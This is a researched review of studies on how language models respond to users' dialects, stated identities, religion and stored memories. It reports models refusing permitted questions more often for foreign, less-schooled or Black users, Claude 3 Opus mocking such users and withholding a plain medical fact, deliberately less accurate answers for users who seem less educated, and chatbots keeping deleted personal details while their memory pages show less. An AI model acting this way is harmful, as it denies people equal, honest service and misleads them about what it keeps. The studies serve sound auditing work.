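Bui's team also found that errors alone don't explain the models' bias against dialect. They garbled the standard German texts by giving each word a 50% chance of being misspelled, deleted, replaced or joined by an extra word. For every trait except friendliness, the models showed more bias against the real dialect than against the garbled text, and most of these differences were statistically significant.

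### From judging a writer to serving one

As with caste, a model can link a dialect with bad traits without giving its speakers worse help.

For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) collected letters, Reddit posts and text messages in ten varieties of English, sent them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had native speakers of each variety rate the replies. Compared with replies to standard American and standard British English, raters found replies to the other eight varieties, which included African American, Indian, Jamaican, Nigerian and Scottish English, 19% worse for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for comprehension.

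The researchers also told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imitate the writer's style. GPT-4 understood the texts better and came across as warmer, but its replies contained 18% more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's. The researchers tested GPT-4 only with this instruction, so the evidence about ordinary replies comes from an early ChatGPT model. The texts also differed in subject and genre between varieties, and each variety had its own raters. Those differences, which a counterfactual audit would have removed, could explain some of the gap between varieties.

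Harvey and colleagues ran a counterfactual audit of Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app. They took example questions that Amazon had published and rewrote them in African American English (AAE) and in Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English, using software based on linguists' descriptions of dialects. With variations in punctuation and typing, this produced 720 prompts, which they entered by hand. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in AAE, Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard English.

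Many of Rufus's failures came from a missing "is", which AAE and Singaporean English often leave out, as in "This jacket machine washable?" Rufus treated such questions as product searches and showed other jackets. It failed on 25 of 36 questions without the verb (69%) and 6 of 108 with it (6%).

Rewriting the prompt helps that shopper immediately, but it clears up a misunderstanding rather than masking the shopper's identity. Amazon could also fix the fault by training Rufus on sentences without "is". The audit shows a bias against text in AAE, but because software wrote the prompts, it can't show how often real AAE speakers encounter that bias.

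Vocabulary can cause the same kind of failure. Burke (2025), in *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers*, reports that the city council's AI assistant in Derby, England, struggled to understand a local radio presenter who called it on air in July 2025. She used local words such as "mardy", for someone who complains, and "duck", a term of affection.

### Typing errors and second-language English

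Typing errors made Rufus worse for everyone. In one case it misread "olde TVs", a mistyping of OLED, as televisions with a "vintage aesthetic". Error rates were highest for prompts that combined dialect and typos, which suggests that Rufus was less able to recover the meaning when a prompt had both. But when the dialect and standard English prompts both had typos, the only significant gap in incorrect answers that Harvey and colleagues report is between Singaporean and standard English. Each combination of dialect and typing had only 30 prompts, so the audit could easily have missed smaller gaps.

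There is less evidence on second-language English. Many speakers of Indian, Nigerian and Kenyan English learned another language first, and Fleisig and colleagues had raters assess replies to all three varieties. They also measured the share of a text's distinctive features that reappeared in GPT-3.5's reply. It was 78% for standard American English, 16% for Indian, 13% for Nigerian and 10% for Kenyan English. A low share isn't bad service in itself, since a Kenyan user may be happy with an answer in standard English.

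Abdullah and Orji tried to separate nationality from prestige by comparing two kinds of Nigerian English. Nigerian Standard English is the educated, official variety, while many people look down on Nigerian Pidgin as "broken English". They had a language model produce versions of 260 sentences in each, and two native speakers checked the results. They then asked ten open-weight models (which anyone can download) about the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with standard American English, negative adjectives were about 13% more likely after Pidgin and about 15% less likely after Nigerian Standard English (percentages converted from log ratios).

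Signs that a writer is Nigerian are therefore not enough to cause a penalty. Abdullah and Orji argue that models become biased against Nigerian Standard English when the writer is a neighbour or a roommate, but their own averages don't support this. In both settings, negative adjectives became less likely, which favours the writer, and the likelihood of positive ones hardly changed.

None of these studies isolates the mistakes of someone who is still learning English. Kenyan English can leave out "a" and "the", as learners often do, and it isn't known whether a model treats the two kinds of writer differently.

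### Real conversations and factual questions

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used real chats rather than artificial dialect in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models from PRISM, a public dataset that also records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and religion. They added a question to the end of each conversation, as if the same user had asked it. The question had the same wording for everyone, so only the earlier conversation could reveal the user's identity. The two models tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, had to reply with "yes", "no" or a salary in dollars.

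The questions came from five applications and had answers that shouldn't depend on who was asking. A doctor checked the medical ones for this.

| Application | Question | Ethnicity, compared with white users | Gender, compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Should I seek medical help for this symptom? | Most non-white groups got a "yes" more often; users of mixed ethnicity got it less often | Qwen3 sent non-binary users to a doctor less often |
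| Legal information | Do I have this right? | Qwen3's answers favoured Black users more and users of mixed ethnicity less | Llama 3's answers favoured women and non-binary users more |
| Government benefits | Am I eligible? | Less consistent than the gender effect | Women and non-binary users got a "yes" less often |
| Politicised facts | Is climate change making extreme weather worse? | Hispanic users got more liberal answers and Black users more conservative ones | Women and non-binary users got more liberal answers |
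| Salary | What starting salary should I get? | Non-white users got lower figures | Llama 3 gave women higher figures; Qwen3 gave non-binary users higher figures |

The answers also varied with the user's age. Older users were less likely to be told to see a doctor about the same symptom, received lower salary figures for the same qualifications, and got more conservative answers to factual questions.

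The researchers used two scores. The sensitivity score is the share of questions on which a group's answers differ significantly from those of a reference group, such as white users or men. For Llama 3's medical advice to Black users, it was a little under 50%. The bias score measures whether the differences go in the same direction across all questions in an application. If a model said "yes" more often to Black users on 25 questions out of 100 and less often on another 25, the sensitivity score would be 50%, but the bias score could be zero.

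Sensitivity can be high even when the effects are small, because with thousands of conversations even slight differences are statistically significant. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. On the yes-or-no questions, most of the charted bias scores for gender and ethnicity are within about 0.1 of zero on a log-odds scale. A shift of 0.1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to roughly 52.5%. For medicine and law, the team also picked the questions on which each model's answers were least certain, where a small influence can most easily change the answer.

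Religion had high sensitivity scores. In some applications, the models changed their answers to at least half of the questions depending on the user's religion, and the same was true of age and region. But the scores don't measure the direction of the change, so they don't show that Muslims, for instance, got worse advice than Christians. The statistical model for religion also didn't control for age, gender or ethnicity, so what looks like an effect of religion may be due to one of those.

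The earlier conversations contained everything the users had talked about, so style may not explain the results, although the paper's title suggests it does. PRISM's researchers had asked many of the users to discuss their values or something controversial, and some may have stated their identity outright. An older user who got a conservative answer about the climate may have defended conservative views in an earlier conversation, and correcting the grammar would not hide those views. The results for Black users are also weak evidence about AAE, since the vast majority of Black participants in the dataset came from Africa.

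### What a rewrite is worth

If a user's writing style affects a model's answer, the user should be able to change the answer by rewriting in another style. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested this on complaints American consumers made about banks and other financial firms. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education and social class, and were told to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a system that outputs probabilities instead of text, then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

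Complaints written in an older, college-educated or higher-class style did slightly better, but on the 1,000 complaints Priest held out for the final test, payout rates never differed by more than 0.5 percentage points. Edits that changed the substance of a case, such as adding a documented bank error with a dollar loss, had 49 to 387 times the effect of style.

Priest then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every stylistic version of 500 of the complaints in one plain, polite style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its class gap by 87%. With Jev, the same rewriting reversed two of the gaps, so a rewrite that removes a disadvantage in one system may create the opposite one in another.

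Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, mostly for reasons unrelated to the kind of person the style suggested. So if a user rewrites a complaint and then gets a refund, the rewrite may not be the reason. However, Priest's styles did not include AAE or any other ethnic dialect, and a complaint to a bank contains many relevant facts. Style might affect the answer more when a request contains fewer of them.

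### Where the effect arises in training

Developers train a model first on web text, then on example answers, and then on pairs of answers with one marked as better, which is called preference training. Hofmann and colleagues trace dialect prejudice to the web text, which includes parodies of African American English (AAE). Developers filtered out open racism and trained models not to express it, but they had no comparable measures against prejudice that never mentions race.

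Two comparisons support this account. GPT-3.5 was trained with human feedback, but its associations with AAE were about as negative as those of its predecessor, GPT-3, which wasn't. Barnhart and colleagues applied three preference-training methods to Llama 3 8B and one of them to Mistral, and the associations hardly changed. Before this training, though, Llama 3 8B linked AAE with both the most and the least flattering traits and standard English with the neutral ones, which differs from the pattern Hofmann's team had found.

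Hofmann's team found that larger models predicted AAE text better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. When Bui and colleagues had models make job and lifestyle decisions, the larger model in a family showed more bias against dialect text in all 22 comparisons where the difference was significant.

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, studied a different effect, the tendency of chatbots to answer everyone in standard English. They wrote 287 requests in several varieties and followed ten families of open models through each stage of training. Their convergence ratio is 1 if replies to two versions of a request differ in dialect as much as the requests do, and 0 if the replies don't differ at all. OLMo-2-7B's ratio for British spelling fell from 0.171 before any chat training to 0.120 after training on example answers and 0.058 after preference training.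 Its ratio for African American English (AAE) began at 0.022 and soon fell to almost zero. The model could still use AAE when asked to, producing its features at more than half their natural rate.

Preference training made replies more standard for everyone, but it did not affect all varieties of English equally. Kou's team measured how much it raised or lowered the probability of a reply that matched the user's variety. After adjusting for how likely each reply was before this training, the team found that it favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, in all ten model families. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the team chose that test after registering its plans, and the registered analysis gave a clear result in only two of the ten families. The test also compares spelling with grammar and slang, which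 may be harder for a model to match.

Dialect is rare in the data that developers use for this step. In two of the preference datasets, fewer than 1% of prompts contained recognisable dialect. To address this, Kou's team added pairs in which the better answer uses the user's dialect, but it took a very large amount of this data to change the model's replies, and the model then overused dialect. It put dialect into replies to people who had written in standard English, and its Singlish was often much thicker than the user's.

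The team tried to correct this with calibrated accommodation pairs, which made up a third of the preference data for a small model, OLMo-2-1B. Some pairs train the model to prefer a reply with about as much dialect as the user's message over a reply in standard English. Others train it to prefer that moderate reply over one with dialect in every sentence. For users who write in standard English, the pairs mark the standard reply as better.

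The method fixed the worst faults. Convergence on dialect features that the model had not trained on rose by 0.173, about four times the gain from the simpler pairs, and users of standard English got almost no unwanted dialect. The density of dialect features in Singlish replies fell from 2.6 times the user's to 0.8 times. But in AAE replies it stayed at only 0.17 times the user's, and the method failed three of the five criteria the team had set in advance. It failed on obedience, for example, because the model still used some dialect when a user asked for standard English. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the method had very little effect.

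None of this tests whether the model rates AAE speakers less favorably or gives them worse advice. A chatbot could learn to answer in a user's dialect and still recommend a lower salary. Some users would also find an imitation of their speech insulting, which is one reason Kou's team lets speakers of each variety decide whether they want it.

### Which results hold for newer models

The drift toward standard English has the best support in recent models. Kou and colleagues found it in two Qwen3.5 models. They also found it for African American English (AAE) in five chatbots already in public use, whose convergence was at most 0.009. Nigerian Pidgin was an exception, since the five chatbots partly replied in Pidgin, with ratios from 0.116 to 0.502.

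Abdullah and Orji also found the negative traits in 2026. In their housing test, negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after AAE than after standard English. But the scores moved almost as much when they replaced the dialect sentences with trivial preferences, such as liking red or liking blue. Some opposites also rose together. For example, Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely, which no stereotype would predict. The formula's scores may partly reflect a model's unfamiliarity with the text.

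Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models from 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, rate tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The tweets were the same translated pairs that Harvey's team had criticised. The models rated the AAE versions lower for intelligence, politeness and articulateness, and the gaps grew when they rated both versions of a tweet together. Training a small Llama model to give both versions equal ratings reduced the gaps for some traits, so developers may be able to reduce this bias more easily by targeting it directly than by training for general good behaviour.

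The original formula is hard to apply to the leading commercial models because it requires the probability of each word, and companies restrict access to those probabilities. Hofmann and colleagues could not run parts of their analysis on GPT-4 because of OpenAI's limits. Nobody appears to have repeated the courtroom experiments, the native speakers' ratings, the Rufus audit or the PRISM test on a flagship model from 2026. The nearest substitute is Tonneau and colleagues' test of GPT-5.2, in which dialect often gave different results from names.

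## Does stating an identity change the answer?

Some users tell a chatbot who they are, for example by writing "I'm an immigrant" or "I didn't get much schooling". This is the easiest cue to hide, because the user only has to delete a sentence. Stating an identity has made some models less accurate, more likely to refuse, or more likely to attribute a user's problems to their group. However, the largest losses occurred in old or small models, and some disclosures improve the answer. As before, the evidence covers how models respond, not how users behave.

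### A biography before the question

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short first-person biographies before 1,000 multiple-choice science exam questions and 817 from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The biographies differed in education, command of English and country. One described a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate, and another described Alexei, who came from a small Russian village, had little schooling and spoke English "but not fancy". GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered every question with the biographies and without any.

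On the misconception questions, all three models did significantly worse for users with little schooling and for non-native speakers than they did with no biography. The drops were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant. The models did worst for non-native speakers with little schooling.

Alexei's schooling, nationality and broken English always appear together, so his results can't show which of them mattered. The team therefore wrote pairs of biographies that differed only in education, with the same hobbies and very similar language. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

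| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, little schooling | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, little schooling | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed with the biography. Claude was about 2 points less accurate for the less educated American than for the educated one, but the same gap between the Iranians was more than 25 points. Llama did much worse with every biography than with none, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. Including any biography seems to have lowered Llama's accuracy, so the educated American would have had as much reason as almost anyone to leave it out.

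The team also tested the models with biographies adapted from those of real doctoral students on university websites. GPT-4 and Llama performed almost equally across countries. Claude did worse for the Iranian students than it did with no biography, but on the misconception questions it did better for the Chinese students (81% to 82%, against 78% with no biography). Being foreign was therefore not a consistent disadvantage even with Claude, which had the largest gaps.

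### Refusals and role-play

Claude 3 Opus refused 3.6% of questions that came without a biography and 3.0% of those from Americans with little schooling, but 10.9% of those from foreigners with little schooling. The other two models refused fewer than 2% whatever the biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, and in under 1% of those to highly educated users. Claude correctly told other users on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, but it declined to discuss the question with a user from a Russian village and proposed talking about fishing or folk music.

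Some replies suggest that Claude misunderstood the task and played the person in the biography instead of answering them. Asked how to beat inflation, Claude replied that people "in my village" did not worry about such things. It answered Jimmy, a Texan with little schooling, as one of "us country folk". A model that treats "Hello, my name is Alexei" as a role may also pick the wrong answers it predicts Alexei would pick, which would lower its accuracy even without any judgment about what Alexei should be told. Role-play can't explain the ovulation reply, which addressed the user as "you", but the study doesn't separate the effect of role-play from that of judgments about what a user should be told.

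Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference training may be part of the cause, because raters who know little about a topic probably prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. A model trained on their ratings could learn to give less accurate answers to users who seem less educated.

The researchers acknowledge that the biographies they generated with a language model are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. Few users would start a conversation with such a biography, although a chatbot's memory feature can give the model similar facts. The three models also date from 2023 and 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how a current flagship model would behave.

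### Stating a race or sounding like it

*Dialect vs Demographics*, by Irti Haq and Belén Saldías, tests whether models react to a user's identity itself or to the user's stating it. They took 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, politics and religion, and had two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, complete each in one sentence.

In three of the six user conditions, the user said he was a sales executive and a Black, white or Singaporean man. In the other three, the user gave no profile, and the instruction was in African American English (AAE), Singlish or standard English (the control). Combined with four topics, these conditions make 24 combinations per model. This factorial design lets researchers estimate the effect of each factor and check whether one changes the effect of another, for example whether a stated race matters more when the topic is politics.

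Qwen never refused. Gemma's refusal rates differed a great deal:

| User's identity | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Stated, Black | 28.9% |
| Stated, white | 20.7% |
| Stated, Singaporean | 18.8% |
| Implied by AAE | 5.4% |
| Implied by Singlish | 0.8% |
| Standard English, no profile | 4.5% |

In about 98% of these refusals, Gemma asked the user to explain or to supply more text. It explicitly declined only 38 times in more than 13,000 requests. Haq and Saldías still count the clarification requests as refusals, because the user has to do more work to get the same sentence. By that count, out of 2,201 requests, the Black user got no answer 637 times and the white user 455 times. The two profiles differ by a single word, so the stated race is by far the most likely cause of that gap.

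Most of the drop in refusal rates in the other conditions came from leaving out the profile, though the paper attributes the low rates to dialect. The control, Standard English without a profile, had a slightly lower refusal rate than AAE, and only Singlish had a lower rate than the control.

The other two measures showed much smaller differences. The first was BERTScore, which estimates how close in meaning a completion is to the original Wikipedia sentence. Scores averaged a little under 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Completions for the users identified as Black and Singaporean scored 0.008 and 0.010 lower, respectively, than those for the user identified as white. Some of this gap could come from friendly remarks, which lower the score without making the fact wrong. For example, after completing a sentence about anarchism in Algeria, Gemma added a good-luck message about the Black user's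 sales work. BERTScore also doesn't measure accuracy well. Completions about one former congressman gave three different years for when he left office.

The second measure was tone. A classifier estimated the probability that a text shows people in a negative light, and the researchers calculated

gap = negativity of the completion − negativity of the Wikipedia sentence

A positive gap means the model's version was harsher than the original. Compared with the stated white user, the gap was 0.005 lower for the stated Black user and 0.008 lower for the stated Singaporean user. Compared with the control, it was 0.006 higher for African American English and 0.016 higher for Singlish. The scale runs from 0 to 1, so the paper's finding of less sanitised content for dialect speakers reflects an average shift of at most 1.6% of the scale.

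### Would hiding have helped?

Gemma's refusals only partly support Haq and Saldías's conclusion that marginalised users have to hide their identity. Gemma refused users more often when they included a profile, especially the Black user. Deleting his profile would have cut his refusal rate from 28.9% to 4.5%, a drop of 24 points, but the white user's rate would have fallen too, by 16 points. With profiles included, the Singaporean user was refused less often than the white user.

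The paper also reports that stating "I am Black" raised the odds of a refusal by 400%. In the raw counts, the odds of refusal were 637 to 1,564 for the Black user and 455 to 1,746 for the white one, an increase of 56%. The 400% figure comes from a statistical model that compares the profiles on the same sentence opening. About two-thirds of the openings had the same outcome in all six conditions, so race made a big difference, but only to a minority of requests.

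This experiment's results are hard to generalise. One of the two models never refused, and Haq and Saldías tested no large commercial system. They used one instruction for each dialect, drafted with help from a language model, and left the rest of the request in standard English. Any oddity in those two instructions could have affected thousands of completions. Finishing a Wikipedia sentence is also unlike most of what people ask a chatbot to do. In a longer exchange about a tax problem, for example, the model might give a better answer if it asked a question first. The evidence supports the narrower claim that one small model served a man less reliably if he stated that he was Black.

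### When the user is in distress

People who write to a chatbot about loneliness or despair often include details about themselves. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how six models respond to such messages. They took 1,307 social media posts, most of which expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and excluded any that already mentioned an identity. They gave the models the posts either unchanged or with one of 15 sentences added at the start, which made 16 conditions. Nine of the sentences stated a marginalised identity, such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm gay", four stated a majority identity, such as "I'm White", and two said that the writer was a student or a teacher.

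Safety behaviour barely changed with the stated identity. The models differed widely in how often they recognised a risk of suicide, but each model's rate differed by less than 2 percentage points between marginalised and majority identities. The same was true of how often they pointed the writer to crisis support. No model refused more often when the writer stated a marginalised identity. This offers some reassurance to users who fear that a chatbot will turn them away for being gay or Muslim.

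However, the models explained the writer's suffering differently depending on the stated identity. In one pair of replies to the same post, a model mentioned the "financial worries" of a white writer but the "immigration status" of an immigrant. The post mentioned worries about rent but not immigration. On one of the two collections of posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash blamed the writer's distress on their identity in 8.7% of replies when the writer stated a marginalised identity and 0.3% when they stated a majority one. On the other, the rates were 4.6% and 0.5%. Qwen3.5-9B had almost the same rates, and the other four models did this much less often or almost never.

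Immigrants received the worst replies. Gemini attributed their distress to being an immigrant in 14% of replies on one collection and 34% on the other. Yet across all the models, fewer than 3% of replies to immigrants mentioned a support service for their group, compared with 15% to 28% of replies to LGBTQ+ writers.

The models blamed distress on being a student or a teacher in at most 1.4% of replies. This weakens the defence that people usually mention things because they are relevant, and that a writer who opens with "I'm an immigrant" is therefore hinting at a cause. The same reasoning would apply to "I'm a teacher". A better defence is that discrimination harms the mental health of marginalised groups on average, but that doesn't show why a particular person is unhappy. The model may guess the cause correctly, but it is still a cause the writer hadn't given.

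A second language model, GPT-5-nano, made these judgments. One of the researchers checked 50 of them and disagreed with only one.

The team also tested instructions it had written with a clinician. With these, the models blamed distress on a marginalised identity in fewer than 1% of replies and gave crisis resources in 93% to 100%. The models also said less about identity of any kind, so they may have left out things that a writer would have found helpful.

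### LGBTQIA+ disclosures in the ChatGPT app

Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, found a similar pattern in the ChatGPT app. Most audits use a developer interface instead. In March 2026 they gave ChatGPT 5.3 fifty questions that people had sent to an online counselling site about depression, anxiety, self-esteem and break-ups. Each question had three versions: the original, one from a straight person, and one from a gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer or transgender person. The researchers ran each version three times in new chats.

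ChatGPT never refused to answer, and its practical advice was much the same across the versions. It mentioned the stated identity in its answers to 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions but only 2 of the 50 straight ones. In 9 of the LGBTQIA+ cases, the researchers judged that it dwelt on the identity unnecessarily. ChatGPT told a man who asked why he could no longer laugh that gay men often use humour "as a social shield". It told another, who asked about depression caused by chronic pain, not to isolate himself, "especially as a gay man".

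The researchers counted a behaviour if it occurred in any of the three runs, which makes it look more common than it is. If ChatGPT had mentioned the identity in only one run for each of those 39 questions, 26% of individual replies would have mentioned it. The contrast with the straight versions is still large, since the same rule applied to both.

One reply contained a different kind of error. A woman asked whether the voices in her head would stop and whether her medication could be causing them. She had not mentioned her sexuality, but ChatGPT assured her that being bisexual was not something that needed to stop. The study doesn't explain the error, but the researchers used the app's default settings, so ChatGPT may have remembered something from an earlier test in the same account. If so, users who leave their identity out of a sensitive question could still get an answer influenced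 by an earlier conversation in which they mentioned it.

For most of these questions, a gay user who deleted "I'm gay" would have received equally good practical advice with less speculation about his life. He would also have been less likely to hear about a helpline for gay people.

### A disclosure that makes the answer safer

Some disclosures protect the user. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used 97 questions from an online eating-disorder community. The writers often asked for help losing weight, and many questions contained signs of illness without stating it. The researchers sent each question to three open models, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6-27B, both alone and with 16 short biographies. The biographies varied the user's race, gender and body mass index (BMI), and most also disclosed an eating disorder.

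Another model, Claude, rated each reply on seven kinds of risk, such as encouraging disordered behaviour. A low risk earned 2 points, a medium risk 1 and a high risk 0. The safety score was

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₇) / 14

where each s is the number of points for one kind of risk. A reply with five low risks, one medium and one high would score 11/14, or 79%. Moving one risk from high to low adds 2/14, or about 14 points.

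Biographies raised the average score by 6 to 8 points, and those that disclosed an eating disorder raised it by 10 to 14. High-risk ratings were about twice as common without a biography, so the models often missed the warning signs in the question itself. A user who hid the illness, perhaps from shame, would have received more dangerous advice. (Some might prefer that advice, because they see their eating as a route to a goal and not as a symptom. They would then regard the safer answer as the worse one.)

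The other details in the biographies also affected the score. Gemma's and GLM's replies were about 15 points safer for users with a low BMI than for users with a high BMI, and Qwen's were 25 points safer. Women got safer replies than men, and white users got safer replies than Black or Asian users, but most of these gaps were under 5 points. This pattern fits the stereotype that eating disorders affect thin white women. Part of the BMI gap may be justified, since a very thin person who wants to lose weight is in obvious danger. But people with a high BMI can have eating disorders too, and the test questions came from a community for people with these disorders.

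A clinician who rated a sample of the replies gave the same rating as Claude in 74% of cases, and Claude was more likely to underestimate the risk than to overestimate it. These errors affect the absolute scores more than the gaps between users, unless Claude shares the models' stereotypes.

### Stated religion

A good audit of religion would keep the user's request the same and change only the faith. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) includes such questions. In one, a new member of an engineering team states that they are Christian, Muslim, Hindu or Jewish, and asks for a short introduction that does not mention religion. This user is willing to tell the model their religion but wants to conceal it from colleagues.

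The distress audit is one of the few controlled tests of a user's own stated religion, since its opening sentences included "I'm Muslim" and "I'm Christian." The models attributed distress to being Muslim in at most 1.6% of replies, far less often than they attributed immigrants' distress to being an immigrant. They named a support service for the user's group in 8% to 16% of replies to Muslim and Black users.

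*JaleesBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants as spiritual companions for Muslims, found a much bigger effect. On everyday problems with no religious content, general-purpose models quoted the Qur'an or a saying of the Prophet in about 2% of first replies when they were not told the user's faith. When they were told that the user was a practising Muslim, the rate on the same problems rose to between 64% and 98%, depending on the model. Some users would welcome this, but the benchmark penalizes replies that press verses on someone who didn't ask for them. The percentages also don't measure whether the quotations were accurate.

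Models also bring religion into financial advice. Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, had the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok write 432 emails in mid-2025. In each, a financial adviser wrote to a client about buying shares, a house or life insurance, and the adviser and the client could each be Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion. Only 12% to 18% of the emails were free of religious language. In one of the sixteen pairings, neither person had a stated religion, and those emails were always free of religious language. Excluding them, the share falls to roughly 7% to 13%, depending on the model.

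These figures probably overstate what a user would see. The instruction gave almost no details apart from the two religions, so a model could reasonably take them as a request for religious content. More surprisingly, when only the adviser had a religion, the models usually wrote to the client as if the client shared it. This happened in 21 of 27 combinations of religion, topic and model. The study covers language, not whether the models recommended different investments. The adviser and the client are also both characters in the request, so the emails are weak evidence of how models would treat a Muslim user who asks for advice directly.

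*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) reports that models answer questions about converting between two religions differently depending on the direction of the conversion. The topic changes along with the religion, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of identity. Some faiths seek converts and others discourage them, so an even-handed adviser might also give different answers. The researchers do not call the differences bias.

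There seem to be no good audits of less direct signs of faith, such as a message that opens with "salaam", a question about interview clothes that mentions a headscarf, or a request to plan a working day around prayers. In a test on real conversations, Kearney and colleagues found that answers varied with the user's religion, but they did not find that users of any religion got worse answers. If a Muslim user drops the greeting because it might lead to a worse answer, researchers have neither confirmed nor refuted that suspicion.

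### Telling tailoring from stereotyping

People who state an identity often want the model to use it. If someone mentions being trans when asking how to find a doctor, a model that ignored this would serve them badly. An audit that counts every difference between answers with and without a stated identity as bias would therefore penalise some good advice.

Callihoo and colleagues propose that an identity should affect the answer only when it is clearly connected to the user's concern. Goel and colleagues distinguish between acknowledging an identity, exploring whether it matters, and asserting that it does. If an immigrant writes that they are worried about rent, the model can ask whether their immigration status adds to the worry, but it has no grounds for asserting that it does. Goel and colleagues also cite research with autistic users in which stereotyped assumptions shaped the advice.

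The correct answer to a factual question is usually the same whoever asks. For example, the day on which ovulation usually occurs doesn't depend on whether a neuroscientist or a fisherman is asking. A model may use plainer words for someone who says they had little schooling, and many people would appreciate that. But withholding the fact, giving a less accurate one or imitating the user's accent is stereotyping. Some answers do depend on the user's identity, such as whether their immigration status allows them to take a job, and the model can then state the rule that makes the difference.

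Advice is harder, because an identity can be relevant without determining the right answer. Suppose a Muslim user asks how to pay for a first house. Many Muslims avoid ordinary mortgages because Islamic law forbids interest, and some lenders offer alternatives. A helpful answer would compare ordinary mortgages as it would for anyone else, mention ways to buy without paying interest, and ask whether the user wants them. A stereotyping answer would assume the user is devout, leave out the ordinary mortgages, and perhaps quote scripture. Both answers mention religion, but only the first gives the user every option that other people get.

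A user who fears the second answer could leave out "I'm Muslim" and ask how to buy a house without paying interest. This would still give the model the user's requirement, though the model might infer the reason for it.

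## Can a user keep a model from guessing who they are?

A user who deletes "I'm Muslim" from a question hides one cue, but the model may still have the user's name in its memory, last week's question about Ramadan, or the user's voice. Users can find and remove much of what a chatbot has stored about them, although deletion doesn't always work. They have far less control over what a model infers from their interests, wording and voice. Removing cues usually narrows the differences in how a model treats different groups, but a model can also guess someone's background correctly without treating them differently.

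### Eight routes

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited the memory of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. All five had memory on unless users opted out. The rows on memory and earlier chats in this table draw on that audit.

| Route | Can the user see it? | Can the user close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | Yes, in the profile | Usually, by entering another name |
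| Custom instructions | Yes, the user wrote them | Yes, by editing or deleting them |
| Saved memory | Partly: ChatGPT, Claude and Replika listed some of it, Gemini none | By opting out or deleting it, though deletion was often incomplete |
| Earlier chats | Yes, in the chat history | By opting out or deleting them, with the same problem |
| Uploaded files and pasted text | Yes | Yes, by editing them first |
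| Topic | Yes | Only by asking about something else |
| Wording | Yes, but people overlook their own habits | By rewriting the message |
| Voice | Users know how they sound, but not what the model infers from it | By typing, or with software that alters the voice |

Settings cover only the first four routes. For the others, the user has to think about every message.

Even a memory setting that worked perfectly would not stop a model from inferring things about a user. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. She hasn't described her health, her role at work or her relationship with the manager, but a model can plausibly infer all three from the request.

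### What the memory page leaves out

ChatGPT saves most memories without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 people who had donated their ChatGPT data. Only 4% of the entries followed a request to remember something. Under OpenAI's stated policy, ChatGPT should not store sensitive information such as race, religion or health unless the user asks. But 7% of the entries contained data that European privacy law treats as especially sensitive, and 54% of the participants had at least one such entry. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o sorted the entries and its labels matched the researchers' only 74% of the time.

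Users can review the entries in a chatbot's saved memory, but the list may be incomplete. Jarin and colleagues invented two people, each with 83 personal details unusual enough that a chatbot would be unlikely to guess them. They worked the details into ordinary requests, deleted the chats but kept the saved memory, and then asked about each detail. ChatGPT could state 71% of the details, but its memory page showed only 40%. Gemini could state 30%, and its memory page showed none. For Claude, both figures were 25%.

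The researchers then also deleted the saved memory and waited 48 hours. ChatGPT still answered 26.7% of direct questions with the right detail, Copilot 23.8%, Replika 13.4%, Claude 0.6% and Gemini none. The details ChatGPT gave included one person's coming out and a work visa approval. The audit tested deletion, not the opt-out, so a user who turns memory off from the start may be better protected.

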